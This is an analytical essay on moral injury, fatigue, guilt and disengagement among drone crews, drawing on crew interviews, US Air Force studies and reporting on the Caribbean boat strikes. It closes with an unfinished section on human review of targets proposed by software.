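Crews can therefore suffer over deaths they did not cause. A pilot called Johnny was watching a road for threats to allied troops when a bomb hidden beneath a puddle destroyed their vehicle. Neither the camera nor the soldiers' hand-held detectors had detected the bomb. Another crew member, Simmo, watched a man behead a prisoner and had no way to intervene. Lee thinks that watching such events without being able to stop them is one of the most likely causes of moral injury in Reaper crews. Many crew members see themselves as protectors, which may make them especially vulnerable.

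Because a Reaper crew stays to assess the damage, it may see relatives receive the body. Blair and House retell a case in which a pilot, who was a father, waited hours for a terrorist facilitator to walk far enough from his child. The missile killed the man but not the child, who then came back and began arranging the pieces of his father's body into a human shape. The strike had gone perfectly by the standards of the approval process, but the pilot asked for another crew to take over.

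In 2011, a British drone crew struck a Taliban vehicle full of explosives. The crew's intelligence and approvals were in order, but the strike also killed several civilians. It was the first strike for Jamie, the mission intelligence coordinator, who had joined to make a positive difference after serving on the ground in Afghanistan. He and the crew kept watching for hours as people removed the bodies. He told Lee that he would never forget it and never wanted to.

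Getting used to killing can also cause distress. Jake, a sensor operator, could work through the reasons for killing fighters who would otherwise harm other people. He still hated having killed, and hated that he now seemed able to live with it.

Reactions varied widely, and Lee found no common pattern across the squadrons. One very experienced crew member described being "absolutely cold" during a strike, and a former member said he had enjoyed the work. Lee found that most people fell between the few who reacted this way and the small number who were severely affected. He suspects that differences in empathy explain part of the variation, but he did not measure empathy.

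### When doubt comes later

New information can change what a strike means to the people who carried it out. Bennet Miller, a former US Air Force intelligence analyst, told the New York Times about one such strike (Philipps, 2025, *Troops Involved in Boat Strikes Face a 'Moral Injury' Risk, Experts Say*). His team followed an Afghan man whom the command requesting the mission described as a top Taliban financier. They watched him eat with his family and play with his children. One morning, as he left his house, the command ordered the strike that killed him.

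A week later the same name was back on the strike list. Miller concluded that his team had killed the wrong man, and he said similar mistakes happened with two other targets. He no longer trusted the intelligence, but he felt unable to refuse the work. He became suicidal, went into hospital in 2019 and left the Air Force on medical grounds.

His account shows a weakness in the protection that Blair and House describe. They argue that crews cope better when they know enough about a target to agree with the decision to kill him. This protects crews only as long as the information isn't proved wrong. If a crew accepts a strike because the man finances the Taliban, and then learns that he did not, they no longer have a reason for killing him but still remember seeing him with his children.

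Peter Kilner, a former infantry officer who taught ethics at West Point, told Philipps that troops often have few misgivings at the time, and that the injury can take hold "much later". A questionnaire given soon after a strike could therefore miss people who become distressed after learning more or having longer to think.

### Which events do the most harm

Individual stories show how an injury can develop. To find out which part of the experience matters most, researchers have to compare crew members who had different experiences, as two US Air Force studies have done.

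In a 2018 study, researchers interviewed 74 Predator and Reaper crew members about their emotional reactions to weapon strikes. Those who had seen civilian casualties were 1.91 times as likely to report negative reactions as those who had not. The relative risk was almost the same, 1.94, for seeing unintended damage to things other than people. No other factor the researchers examined was associated with a higher risk: age, gender, marital status, dependents at home, years in the job, earlier military service and combat deployments, the number of strikes, familiarity with the target, or whether the video was high or standard definition.

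Crew members reacted worse when they saw a strike hurt or destroy something they had not meant to hit. Those who knew the target well or had a sharper picture did not react worse, and neither did those involved in more strikes. These results fit poorly with the idea that a clear view and long watching cause the injury by themselves, or that every killing adds to the harm. The camera may contribute mainly by showing the crew the unintended damage.

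But with only 74 people, the study could easily have missed a real effect of familiarity. Standard-definition video may also have been clear enough to show a person's daily life, so the comparison provides little evidence about what would happen without video. The two positive results are imprecise as well. The 95% confidence interval for civilian casualties runs from 1.11 to 3.26, so the true increase in risk could be anywhere from about a tenth to more than threefold. If the dozen or so tests were independent, at least one factor would appear significant by chance a little under half the time. A negative reaction to a strike is also not necessarily moral injury.

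The second study measured moral injury directly. Colon Rivera and colleagues presented it at a US military health conference in August 2026, with data from about 375 active-duty drone personnel. Participants reported how often they had experienced 16 kinds of remote combat event. The researchers sorted these into six groups: friendly forces, enemy forces, non-combatants, violent acts, weapons, and a sense of responsibility. Participants also rated the support they received from colleagues and leaders.

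The researchers then ran 128 separate analyses, one for each combination of the 16 events, two kinds of support and four moral injury scores (witnessing, one's own acts, betrayal and the overall total). Each analysis tested whether the event was related to moral injury, whether support was, and whether support changed the effect of the event.

To compare the sizes of these effects, the researchers used a measure called partial eta squared:

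partial η² = variation due to the effect ÷ (variation due to the effect + unexplained variation)

By convention, 0.01 is a weak effect, 0.06 moderate and 0.14 strong. They averaged this measure across the analyses and counted how many effects were statistically significant, since about 5% would be significant by chance even if no effect were real.

Exposure to remote combat was related to moral injury about twice as strongly as social support was. Events that involved non-combatants and events that made people feel responsible were most strongly linked to moral injury, especially to the witnessing score. The finding about non-combatants agrees with the 2018 interviews. The finding about responsibility may matter more for people who approve a machine's actions, because someone can feel responsible for a decision without seeing its results on video.

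Support changed the effect of combat events only weakly. Roughly 10–15% of the tests for this were significant, two to three times as many as chance would predict. This is weaker evidence than it seems because all 128 analyses used the same people and many of the scores overlap, so one unusual group of respondents could produce a cluster of significant results.

The correlation between non-combatant events and the witnessing score may come partly from counting the same event twice. The study used the Moral Injury Events Scale, which mixes events with their effects. Someone who has watched a strike kill a child will probably report it on both the combat exposure questionnaire and the moral injury scale.

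Like the earlier surveys, the study questioned people only once, so it cannot show whether feeling responsible for a death leads to moral injury, or whether people who are already troubled look back and feel more responsible.

The study also missed people who had left, and Colon Rivera and colleagues suggest that those with the most injurious experiences may be more likely to leave. Suppose that 30 of 100 heavily exposed crew members develop a moral injury, and 20 of them leave while everyone else stays. A survey of the remaining 80 would find ten injured people, or 12.5% instead of 30%, so heavy exposure would look much less harmful than it was. This could be one reason why the study found that support had inconsistent effects at different levels of exposure.

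Comparing crews who carry out strikes with crews who only do surveillance would help separate the effects of killing from those of watching. In their literature review, *Application of unmanned aerial vehicles in modern battlefields*, Xue, Sun and colleagues (2026) report that strike crews have more moral distress than surveillance-only crews, though possibly no more PTSD. They describe the evidence as preliminary.

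### What ten British interviews add

Neither Air Force study has much on how a unit's working habits contribute to moral injury. CREST's *Understanding moral injury in police online child sex crime investigators* describes a British project that began by re-analysing ten interviews with RAF Reaper crew members, which Lee had collected for his earlier research. The researchers looked for signs of moral injury in work done through a screen, then used what they found to plan interviews with police officers who view images of child abuse.

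A summary of what appears to be the same analysis of ten people (seven men and three women) lists four burdens that together contributed to moral injury: traumatic material on screen, unwelcome sharing of experiences, poor psychological preparation and intense scrutiny. Three of the four depend on how the organisation trains, supervises and talks to its crews. Lee similarly suggests that the way some crew members talk about killing may injure more empathetic colleagues.

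Ten interviews are too few to show how common these problems are, and without a comparison group they cannot show that crews with better preparation or less scrutiny would suffer less. They do suggest questions that the American study, which concentrated on combat events and support, did not cover.

### How a lawful killing can still injure

Military law and the traditional ethics of war apply two main tests to a strike. Under the principle of discrimination, the crew must not deliberately attack civilians. Under the principle of proportionality, the expected harm to civilians must not be excessive relative to the military gain. A strike can pass both tests and still kill civilians, as Jamie's apparently did.

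Enemark argues that people who kill also judge themselves by their own beliefs about how a good person behaves. A soldier who kills a civilian by accident may get little comfort from hearing that only deliberate killing breaks the rules. If he believes that taking a human life is wrong in itself, he may feel guilty even about killing an enemy fighter.

This part of the argument follows almost directly from the definition of moral injury. Enemark says he aims to highlight the risk, not to measure how often the injury occurs. He accepts that many people kill without being morally injured. For some, knowing that the strike was lawful is enough to prevent it. Others rely on moral disengagement, ways of thinking that keep them from blaming themselves, such as seeing the target as less than human.

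Enemark proposes that governments could restrict drone strikes to protect crews as well as the people below, for instance by allowing strikes only when friendly ground forces need immediate defence. The argument has to rest on the harm to crews, because their guilt does not show whether a strike was wrong. A person can feel guilty about a justified killing or feel no guilt about an atrocity.

He also thinks the daily drive home makes the injury more likely. Deployed soldiers spend months in a place where killing is part of the job, among comrades who share the experience. A drone crew member returns every day to a family and a society in which killing is forbidden, and the contrast may make each strike harder to justify. In the 2018 interviews, crew members with dependents at home were not at higher risk, but this is only a weak test of his idea because those without dependents also went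 home to civilian life after work.

### Does the crew's safety make killing wrong?

Enemark's most contentious reason is that drone crews kill without risking their own lives. On one traditional view, soldiers are permitted to kill partly because they accept the danger of being killed. Without that danger, crew members may feel that they are slaughtering people instead of fighting them. Brandon Bryant, a former US sensor operator, helped to track five men carrying explosives through Afghanistan. The crew waited until the men were asleep and then killed them, which Bryant later called "cowardly murder".

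Pilots and soldiers had similar feelings long before drones. Frank Percy Crozier, a First World War sniper, came to believe that shooting men who were not threatening him was murder. In 1991, some American pilots had misgivings about attacking Iraqi troops who were retreating from Kuwait and could not defend themselves.

As a claim about what makes killing permissible, the argument is weak. A police marksman on a safe rooftop may shoot a hostage-taker because the hostage is in danger, and the marksman's own safety is irrelevant. Putting a drone pilot in danger would make the fight more equal, but it would not give the pilot a better reason to fire. Safety may even make it easier to act well. Marcus Schulzke, whose work Enemark discusses, argues that people who don't have to defend themselves can follow stricter rules, since they can wait and look again.

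The RAF officer Rebecca Woolley points out in *Remotely Piloted Air Systems and Moral Injury* (2025) that drone crews, because they are safe, cannot justify killing as self-defence. They have to justify it by the need to protect someone else. Blair and House describe the crew's situation as "kill or someone else will be killed", rather than the usual "kill or be killed".

Enemark's argument is more likely to be right as a claim about how killing feels. A crew member raised on the idea of a fair fight may judge himself by it whether or not it is good philosophy. But Enemark's examples combine the killer's safety with the victim's helplessness (Bryant's targets, for instance, were asleep), so it is hard to tell which caused the guilt.

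A drone crew providing close air support defends troops under fire, and it is just as safe as when it kills a sleeping man. Yet Blair and House describe successful close air support as a cause for celebration, and Enemark himself expects it to be less injurious than hunting an individual far from any battle. The crew's safety alone therefore cannot explain the difference. Whether someone needed protection at that moment seems to matter more. Neither Air Force study tested this directly, because all the crews in both were out of danger.

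### Betrayal and the boat strikes

In Jamie's case, the crew believed in the mission, but the strike had a result nobody wanted. If a crew comes to believe the mission itself is wrong, even a strike that hits only the intended people can cause moral injury. If the crew trusted the leaders who ordered the strike, they may also feel betrayed, and more careful aim would not prevent that.

The American campaign against boats in the Caribbean and the eastern Pacific, which began on 2 September 2025, is a current example. The Trump administration says that the boats carry drugs and that the United States is in an armed conflict with the cartels. Critics say that the military is illegally killing unarmed civilians. Nearly 11 months into the campaign, *Killing Spree* (Walsh, 2026) counted 221 deaths in videos that senior officials had posted online.

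Philipps reported in December 2025 that the boat strikes could affect hundreds of service members. Analysts, linguists and surveillance teams help choose which boat to strike. If a drone carries out the strike, its crew is also involved, and staff in operations centres watch. The teams may have watched the target for days and seen people hug their children before setting out.

Two survivors of the first strike clung to the wreckage for nearly an hour and signalled for help before a second missile killed them. *What the law says about killing survivors of a boat strike* (Finley, 2025) cites legal experts who said that killing survivors in this way would be a crime whether or not the United States was in an armed conflict. According to Newsday, the White House said the second strike was in self-defence and complied with the law.

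Service members have a duty to refuse illegal orders, but they cannot easily find out whether an order is illegal. Brenner Fissell, a law professor who helps run the Orders Project, an advice service for troops, told Philipps that anyone who refused would probably face charges immediately. A judge might vindicate them much later, after they had lost their job. People who carry out a strike under that pressure may blame both themselves and the leaders who put them in that position.

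Some U.S. military members worried about their legal liability for boat strikes have sought advice outside the military, including staff officers and at least one drone pilot, according to WRVO's *U.S. military members fear personal legal blowback tied to boat strikes* (2025). Fear of prosecution is not moral injury, since a person can worry about a trial without feeling guilty. But two people who contacted the support group Quaker House also had moral objections, according to a broadcast on WUKY (2025). They were willing to take part in defence but did not want to kill people outside the laws of war.

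In June 2026, The Intercept's *Top Pentagon Official Admits Boat Strike May Have Killed Victims* reported that the first boat may have been carrying victims of human trafficking. It was the only boat on which ten or more people had died. Anyone who had helped destroy it believing that everyone aboard was a smuggler now had to consider that some of the dead might have been trafficking victims.

Nobody has published measurements of moral injury among these crews, so the risk is a prediction from earlier research. *The Potential for Moral Injury in the Caribbean* (Chuck Hill's CG Blog, 2026) describes an article in the US Naval Institute's journal *Proceedings* that makes a similar prediction by comparison with the capture of a Cuban fishing boat in the Spanish-American War. That capture may have led to at least one suicide. The comparison is suggestive but provides no data about people serving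 today.

When Philipps wrote, no service member had complained publicly about the boat strikes. That is little evidence that they were unharmed, given the penalties for refusing and the experience of troops in an earlier campaign. During Trump's first term, a secret task force with loosened rules repeatedly ordered strikes that hit civilians in Syria and Iraq. The troops involved raised no public outcry, but in private some wept or turned to drugs, and many left the field as soon as their assignments ended. The boat strikes have continued. Ceder (2026) reported in *US kills 6 in alleged drug boat strike as legal concerns persist* that a strike on 30 November 2026 killed six people and that the strikes' legality remains in dispute.

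## How stress, guilt and cynicism change decisions to strike or refuse

An exhausted, guilty or cynical crew member may judge a strike differently from a rested colleague who still believes in the work. No published study appears to have tested this by comparing crews' mental states with the quality of their decisions. Researchers have asked crews how they behaved and how tired they felt. Studies of doctors' errors and laboratory studies of obedience apply to drone crews only by inference.

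### What crews told Campo about refusing

Campo, an Air Force officer who had flown both drones and F-16s, interviewed 111 pilots and sensor operators from 13 squadrons who had all killed by drone. Of these, 94% described some psychological response to their first kill. That figure is a poor measure of guilt because it includes positive responses, such as new confidence or a wish to keep doing the job. About a third reported negative emotions such as remorse or sadness. For 9% of the group, these emotions lasted more than two days, and for 6% they disrupted work or private life.

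Feeling bad about a killing did not usually make people want to stop. Only seven of the 111 said their first kill had left them averse to killing or wanting to leave the job, while 69% became more committed or more confident. One sensor operator could not sleep after his first strike and eventually went to a chaplain, but he still felt he had done "great things for myself, the squadron, and our nation".

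Campo regards some distress as a good sign. He argues that if nobody had reacted badly to killing, the Air Force should have worried that its crews no longer understood what they were doing. He wants leaders to prepare and support people without trying to eliminate the reaction. His argument would be stronger if people who were troubled by one strike took more care over the next, but the interviews do not show whether they did.

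His best evidence of care comes from the 22 people, more than a third of those he asked, who said they had intervened in a strike. In each account, the crew had been told to strike, but something "did not feel right", so they looked further and then recommended or demanded another course.

These are the crews' own accounts, and people may remember a refusal that saved a child better than one that let an armed man escape. Campo asked about strikes that crews almost carried out, so the answers would not include strikes that felt wrong but went ahead. The accounts also don't show whether crew members who intervened were more or less distressed than their colleagues.

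Four of the 111 (about 4%) had opted out of a mission because they were uncomfortable with it. Two told their leaders, and the other two quietly arranged the flying schedule so that nobody would know why. Four more were averse to killing but carried on out of duty or loyalty to the squadron. A psychologist told Campo that at least ten crew members at one wing had come off flying duties over four years because they were averse to killing.

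Secret avoidance would be easy to miss. Of the people Campo interviewed, 37.5% had opted out of flying or of a strike mission at least once, most often because shift work had worn them out. A leader who heard that someone was too tired to fly would have little reason to suspect another motive.

Being open could also damage a crew member's standing with colleagues. One crew member recalled a pilot who announced at the start of a mission that he was "not a shooter". The crew member finished the flight, refused to fly with him again, and accused such people of putting ground troops at greater risk. Others described a strike as a source of "street cred", and 28% said they viewed colleagues differently depending on whether those colleagues had killed.

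Avoiding a mission spares the person who avoids it, but unlike vetoing a bad strike, it passes the decision to someone else, who may be less troubled and less careful. If the most reluctant people keep leaving the controls, a squadron could become more willing to fire without anyone in it changing their mind. This is an inference, and Campo's sample cannot test it, because he interviewed only people who had killed, which excludes anyone who avoided killing entirely.

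### Why guilt can push either way

Guilt seems likely to make a crew hesitate, but Campo's results suggest it could also make them fire sooner, depending on which mistake they fear.

Campo found that the rate of negative emotions was 28% after first strikes, 53% after missions in which friendly troops were in danger, and 73% after strikes that caused or nearly caused unintended casualties. He describes people in the last group as 7.2 times more likely to react negatively than those in the first, but this is an odds ratio, and the rate was about 2.6 times as high. He could not publish the number of missions for security reasons, but the samples were small.

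The casualty group includes near misses. One crew member said he was almost in tears when he realised what the crew had nearly done, and that it took him a week to get over it. Someone with that memory has a reason to check more carefully next time.

Another man broke down during his interview as he described a mission two years earlier in which friendly troops died while his aircraft circled overhead. He might draw the opposite lesson from that memory, that waiting gets people killed. Campo found that crew members often reacted negatively because they felt they had failed the troops on the ground, whether or not the weapon had hit its target. Nobody has measured how either kind of memory affects the next decision.

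It is also uncertain whether watching a man for a long time makes a crew reluctant to kill him. Several of Campo's interviewees had tracked their targets for long periods, but all of them denied forming any personal connection, and none recalled a particular reaction to those strikes. Blair and House's account of growing empathy may fit some crews, but these interviews do not support it. However, crews have an obvious reason to deny having felt close to a man they killed.

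### Tired crews on 12-hour shifts

Fatigue is the state with the most direct evidence from crews about performance. *U.S. Air Force Special Operations Command Remotely Piloted Aircraft Operator Fatigue Levels* (Scheiman, Chappelle and Sanford, 2018) covers 72 Reaper pilots and sensor operators, about half the aircrew of an understaffed squadron. Leaders had lengthened its shifts from eight hours to 12, and crews worked five shifts in a row before two days off. Crew members filled in questionnaires before and after missions and talked to the researchers during breaks.

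About 62% of respondents said fatigue affected how well they did their job. Pilots reported feeling sleepy in 30% of responses before a mission and 48% afterwards. For sensor operators, the figures were 16% and 38%.

The crews also rated their own performance at different points in a shift, from −3 (their worst) to 3 (their best), with 0 as their usual level. The averages were as follows.

| Shift | At the start | After 3 hours | After 6 hours | After 9 hours | After 12 hours |
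|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day | 0.7 | 1.9 | 1.0 | 0.0 | −1.1 |
| Night | 1.3 | 1.6 | 0.2 | −0.7 | −1.5 |

By these ratings, night crews spent at least the last quarter of the shift below their usual level. Crew members described slower reactions, weaker concentration and trouble switching between tasks. On a separate questionnaire, they rated themselves better at concentrating on one task than at shifting their attention. A tired sensor operator might therefore hold the crosshairs steady but miss a small figure at the edge of the picture, or an analyst's comment that should stop the strike. This is an inference, because the researchers did not examine strike decisions.

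The ratings have other weaknesses. Tired people often misjudge how impaired they are. The crews also knew that their leaders wanted to learn about the effects of longer shifts, so anyone who disliked the new schedule had a reason to emphasize how tired they were. The study is good evidence that crews felt they were working badly late in a shift, but it can't show how many bad strikes a tired crew would approve.

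### The Uruzgan strike

On 21 February 2010, US Army helicopters attacked three vehicles in Uruzgan province, Afghanistan. A Predator crew in Nevada had followed the vehicles for hours and reported on them to US special forces nearby. The ground commander believed insurgents were trying to outflank his troops. But the vehicles held more than 30 civilians, and the attack killed up to 23 people and injured 12, according to U.S. Forces Afghanistan's *U.S. releases Uruzgan investigation findings* (2010).

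The official inquiry, led by Major General Timothy McHale, found that the drone personnel had ignored or played down signs that the convoy was not an attacking force. Its report called the crew's reporting "inaccurate and unprofessional" (quoted in *U.S. report faults drone crew, command posts in Afghan civilian deaths*, Los Angeles Times, 2010). Command posts in Afghanistan also failed to give the ground commander evidence and analysis that the vehicles were not a threat. Six officers received reprimands or admonishments.

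The file contains a dispute about why the crew reported as it did. In *Under Afghan Skies (1)*, published on Geographical Imaginations, the geographer Derek Gregory describes an investigator reviewing the transcript with the crew's commanding officer. The investigator had marked 19 passages in which the crew seemed predisposed to confirm a good target, and 13 in which it had changed the video analysts' assessments to fit that predisposition. McHale blamed a "desire to go kinetic", meaning to use lethal force.

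The commanding officer replied that the controller on the ground had been leaning towards a strike before the crew was. He said the crew's eager remarks had stayed on its own intercom and reflected frustration with analysts who would not commit themselves. Gregory thinks both sides had a point. The crew joined a situation that others already saw as a threat, but then strengthened that view and did nothing to challenge it.

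The official findings do not support the view that cynicism affected this crew's reporting, although someone who knows the burnout surveys might suspect it. The findings list failures of training, communication and decision-making, and do not mention fatigue or burnout. The U.S. Air Force (2010) added differences in experience to that list. Nobody appears to have measured the crew's mental state, but the crew's eagerness to strike looks unlike the withdrawal usual in burnout.

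The case is still relevant because the crew did not fire and did not have the final say. The commander waited several hours before acting, but the wait did little good because the crew's reports to him were slanted and unreliable. A reviewer's state of mind could therefore affect someone else's decision through what the reviewer notices and passes on.

### Burnout and mistakes in medicine

The largest body of evidence on burnout and error comes from studies of doctors. In a 2022 meta-analysis in the *BMJ*, Hodkinson and colleagues pooled the results of many studies. In the 35 that covered patient safety, burned-out doctors had about twice the odds of being involved in an incident that harmed a patient or could have.

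Many of those studies relied on doctors to report their own errors. Burned-out doctors may make more mistakes, but they may also judge themselves more harshly and report errors that a colleague would dismiss. Harsher self-judgment alone would make reported errors rise with burnout, even if patients were no worse off.

Fahrenkopf and colleagues (2008) avoided this problem by having trained staff look for medication errors made by 123 junior doctors at three American children's hospitals. Burned-out doctors made errors at about the same rate as the others, but doctors who screened positive for depression made about six times as many as those who did not. Only about a fifth of the doctors screened positive, so the size of that difference is uncertain. The finding still suggests that studies of burnout may partly measure the effects of depression.

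Errors can also precede burnout. West and colleagues (2006) followed junior doctors at one American hospital over several years. Those with higher burnout were more likely to report a major error in the following months, and those who reported an error then became more burned out. A drone crew could enter the same cycle if they make a bad decision while tired, are troubled by it, and start the next shift in a worse state.

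Tawfik and colleagues (2019) reviewed 123 publications on burnout and quality of care and found more statistically significant results than would be expected given the size of the studies. They concluded that the true effects may be smaller than the published ones.

The association between burnout and reported error is well established in medicine, but the evidence that burnout causes errors is much weaker, and it is weaker still for drone crews. A doctor usually chooses a treatment and carries it out, while a crew member often has to notice a flaw in a plan that other people have already approved. Cynicism might matter more in that situation, since questioning the plan takes more effort than going along with it, but nobody has tested this in drone crews.

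### Acting under orders

A crew member may also check less carefully because someone senior seems to have taken responsibility. The neuroscientist Emilie Caspar and colleagues (2016) studied how orders affect people who can hurt someone else. Volunteers worked in pairs. One could press a key to earn a little money by giving the other a painful electric shock, or press a different key and do no harm. The two took turns in each role. In some rounds they chose freely, and in others the experimenter told them which key to press.

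Each key press produced a tone after a fraction of a second, and the volunteers estimated the delay. People tend to perceive the gap between an action and its result as shorter when they act voluntarily, so psychologists use these estimates as an indirect measure of the sense of agency, the feeling of controlling one's actions and their effects. When the volunteers followed orders, they judged the delays to be longer and said they felt less responsible, and their brains responded less strongly to the tone.

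A 2020 brain-imaging study by Caspar and colleagues found that areas involved in responding to another person's pain were less active when volunteers gave shocks under orders. The volunteers also rated the shocks as less painful, although their strength had not changed.

Some psychologists doubt that time estimates measure agency, because the interval between two events can also seem shorter when people merely watch one cause the other. The reports of feeling less responsible do not depend on time estimates. But the experiments were about how obedience feels and used mild shocks, so they do not establish how often someone under orders would fail to notice that an order was wrong.

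A pilot who hears "cleared hot" has permission to fire, not an order, and has trained for years to make the decision. That training may strengthen the pilot's sense of agency. In another 2020 study, Caspar and colleagues found that people working in a strict military hierarchy had a weaker sense of agency, even when they chose freely, but that trained officers had a stronger one. The study compared different groups at one time, so people with a strong sense of agency may instead be more likely to become officers.

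Laboratory studies have found that orders affect how responsible people feel, but we are inferring that this changes strike decisions. Colon Rivera and colleagues found that feeling responsible for events was among the strongest correlates of moral injury in drone personnel. If the laboratory effect carries over, a procedure that makes people feel less responsible might spare them some distress but also give them less reason to check.

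### Moral disengagement

The psychologist Albert Bandura described eight ways in which people avoid blaming themselves for harm:

- justifying the act by a higher purpose
- giving it a harmless name
- comparing it with something worse
- passing responsibility to an authority
- spreading responsibility across a group
- ignoring or minimising the consequences
- seeing the victim as less than human
- blaming the victim

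A drone strike makes several of these possible. Lawyers, commanders and controllers share in the approval, and "going kinetic" is a milder phrase than "killing someone". Ignoring the consequences is harder because the crew has to watch them.

Osofsky, Bandura and Zimbardo (2005) looked for these habits of thought among prison staff in three American states that carried out executions. Members of the execution teams gave the most justifications for the death penalty and were the most likely to disclaim personal responsibility and see the condemned as less than human. Staff who comforted the families showed these habits least. In both executions and drone strikes, the state authorises the killing and divides the job among many people. The researchers could not tell how far the job had changed people's thinking and how far it had attracted people who already thought that way.

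In drone squadrons, the people least responsible for a strike may find it easiest to disengage. One of Campo's pilots complained that young intelligence staff got so excited watching strikes on large screens that colleagues had to calm them down. Campo suggests that killing can become a kind of sport for people who see it without being responsible for it. But he also heard of intelligence staff who were deeply upset, so having less responsibility did not protect everyone.

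Responsibility did not reliably predict distress within drone crews either. Campo expected pilots to suffer more than sensor operators because pilots have the final say. But after their first kill, 12% of sensor operators were averse to killing or wanted to leave, compared with 2% of pilots. These percentages are uncertain because they represent only six sensor operators and one pilot.

### Can one person be both disengaged and injured?

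Disengagement and moral injury look like opposite failures, because a disengaged person takes too little responsibility for a killing and some injured people take more than their share. Devitt (2022) describes a range of psychological effects, from disengagement to moral injury, in people who work with military AI. The chapter is an argument about how organisations put good people into impossible positions, and Devitt does not measure either state.

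Campo's interviews do not establish whether a person can be both disengaged and morally injured, which would be impossible if the two were opposite ends of one scale. Fourteen people said they sometimes or often felt mentally disconnected from combat, and 13 of them (93%) had reacted psychologically to their first kill. That is almost exactly the rate for everyone he interviewed, so feeling disconnected did not prevent a reaction. But the reactions could be of any kind, including pride, so they do not show that the 13 had a moral injury.

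Campo also thinks that many of the 14 used "disconnected" to mean cut off from the mission. Some were frustrated that they could not plan missions with the troops they supported or talk to them afterwards. Someone who feels disconnected in this way can still feel the full emotional effect of having killed.

One crew member told Campo, "I want to be disconnected. It helps me prevent the remorse." He used detachment to protect himself from guilt he expected to feel. Another pilot insisted that the decision to fire was his because "it's my airplane". Apparently the same man also called himself "the last cog in a wheel of U.S. national policy". He claimed responsibility for the decision but attributed the reasons for it to national policy.

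Moral disengagement and moral injury can also follow each other or occur together. A sensor operator might get through a year of strikes by telling herself that the intelligence must be good, then learn that one target was the wrong man. A researcher might call her disengaged before the news and morally injured after it. She might be both at once if she felt ashamed of that strike but still refused to think about the others.

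Blaming leaders is especially hard to classify. A person who says "they told me he was a Taliban financier" may be shifting responsibility, which Bandura would call disengagement. But if the leaders gave bad information, the same sentence accurately describes a betrayal. Researchers cannot distinguish disengagement from betrayal with a questionnaire that does not ask what happened.

Most likely, disengagement and moral injury are opposite responses to a particular act, and one person can respond differently to different acts or at different times. This is an inference from a few accounts. The possibility matters for decisions because a calm crew member may not be careful, and a distressed one may already have been inattentive for months.

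### Missed bad strikes and blocked good ones

Stress or guilt may affect a reviewer's judgement in two different ways. The reviewer may become less able to tell a bad proposal from a good one, which is a loss of discrimination. Or the reviewer may be as perceptive as before but need more or less suspicion before vetoing, which is a change in the criterion. Signal detection theory, a standard method for studying such judgements, measures the two separately.

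The method starts from two numbers. H is the share of bad proposals that the reviewer vetoes, and F is the share of good proposals that the reviewer vetoes by mistake. Then:

d' = z(H) − z(F)

c = −[z(H) + z(F)] / 2

Here d' is discrimination and c is the criterion. The function z converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0, 80% becomes 0.84 and 5% becomes −1.64. The theory assumes that each proposal arouses some suspicion in the reviewer, and that suspicion follows one bell curve for good proposals and another of the same width for bad ones. The distance between the centres of the curves is d'. The reviewer vetoes any proposal that arouses suspicion above a cut-off, and c is how far the cut-off lies above the midpoint between the two centres. A reviewer with a higher c needs more suspicion to veto a proposal.

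In an invented case, a reviewer sees 1,000 proposed strikes, of which 20 are bad. When rested, she vetoes 80% of the bad strikes and 5% of the good ones, so she misses 4 bad strikes and blocks 49 good ones. Her sensitivity (d') is 2.49 and her response bias (c) is 0.40, where a positive c means she leans toward approving strikes.

Suppose a cynical reviewer has the same d' but raises c to 1.2 because objecting no longer seems worth the trouble. His z(H) is d'/2 − c, or about 0.04, so he vetoes only 52% of the bad strikes. A guilt-averse reviewer, who dreads approving another bad strike, lowers c to −0.4. An exhausted reviewer has the same c as the rested reviewer but half her d'.

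| Reviewer | d' | c | Bad strikes missed (of 20) | Good strikes blocked (of 980) | Share of vetoes that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rested | 2.49 | 0.40 | 4 | 49 | 25% |
| Cynical | 2.49 | 1.20 | 10 | 7 | 59% |
| Guilt-averse | 2.49 | −0.40 | 1 | 196 | 9% |
| Exhausted | 1.24 | 0.40 | 8 | 150 | 7% |

The exhausted reviewer lets through twice as many bad strikes as the rested one and blocks three times as many good ones. The cynical and guilt-averse reviewers each make fewer mistakes of one kind and more of the other. Compared with the rested reviewer, the cynic lets through about 6 more bad strikes and blocks 42 fewer good ones, so he does better only if letting through one bad strike does less harm than blocking about seven good ones. The guilt-averse reviewer lets through 3 fewer bad strikes but blocks 147 more good ones. Her caution is worth it only if letting through one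 bad strike does more harm than blocking about 49 good ones, which may be true if the bad strike would kill a family and blocking a good one only delays an attack.

A leader who judged reviewers by overall accuracy, or by how often their vetoes proved justified, would pick the cynic over the rested reviewer, even though the cynic lets half the bad strikes through. The cynic makes 17 mistakes in 1,000 decisions and the rested reviewer makes 53, but someone who approved everything without looking would make only 20. The cynic's vetoes are also right more often than anyone else's, because he objects only when the problem is glaring.

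The arithmetic is exact, but the link between each state of mind and its numbers is an assumption. Guilt over troops who died while a crew waited could raise the criterion instead of lowering it. Cynicism about leaders could make a reviewer more suspicious of their proposals, while cynicism about the job makes him less willing to argue. Exhaustion might change the criterion as well as discrimination, because a tired person may choose whichever answer takes less effort.

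The model also depends on a suspicious reviewer being able to say no. Bennet Miller, the former intelligence analyst, had stopped trusting the intelligence but still felt unable to refuse the work.

To measure these effects in real crews, researchers would need to know which proposals were bad. That is rarely possible in combat, where nobody learns what a cancelled strike would have done. They could instead use a simulator to test the same crews rested and tired, or to compare people with high and low scores for guilt and cynicism. They would also need many bad proposals. If a reviewer catches 16 out of 20, the reviewer's true catch rate could plausibly be from about 58% to 92%, so a test that small could easily fail to distinguish a rested reviewer from an exhausted one.

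## Approving targets proposed by software

A Reaper crew usually knows a good deal about a target before it fires. The crew may have found a vehicle on its own or followed a man for days. A person who reviews targets proposed by software starts with a name or a set of coordinates already selected as a target, and has to look for reasons to reject it.

### From data to strike

Armed forces collect satellite images, drone video, phone records and intercepted messages, and add them to older database entries about people and buildings. Some of this material is wrong or out of date. Software searches it for anything that resembles a known target, ranks the results and sends the highest-ranked ones to a reviewer. If the reviewer accepts a target, planners match it with a weapon and a commander approves the strike.

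The reviewer loses information when the software reduces a long record to a short proposal. In a hypothetical example, a militant gives his old phone to a cousin. The software links the phone to years of suspicious calls and proposes the cousin as a target. The reviewer gets a name, a score and a location. Unless the proposal also shows when the phone changed hands, the reviewer could study it for an hour without finding the mistake.

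Software can propose many targets in the time an analyst needs to develop one by hand, so reviewers have less time for each one unless commanders add reviewers in proportion. Commanders also have a reason to treat human review as a delay at the start of a war, when they want to hit as much as possible before the enemy disperses.

### Twenty seconds a target

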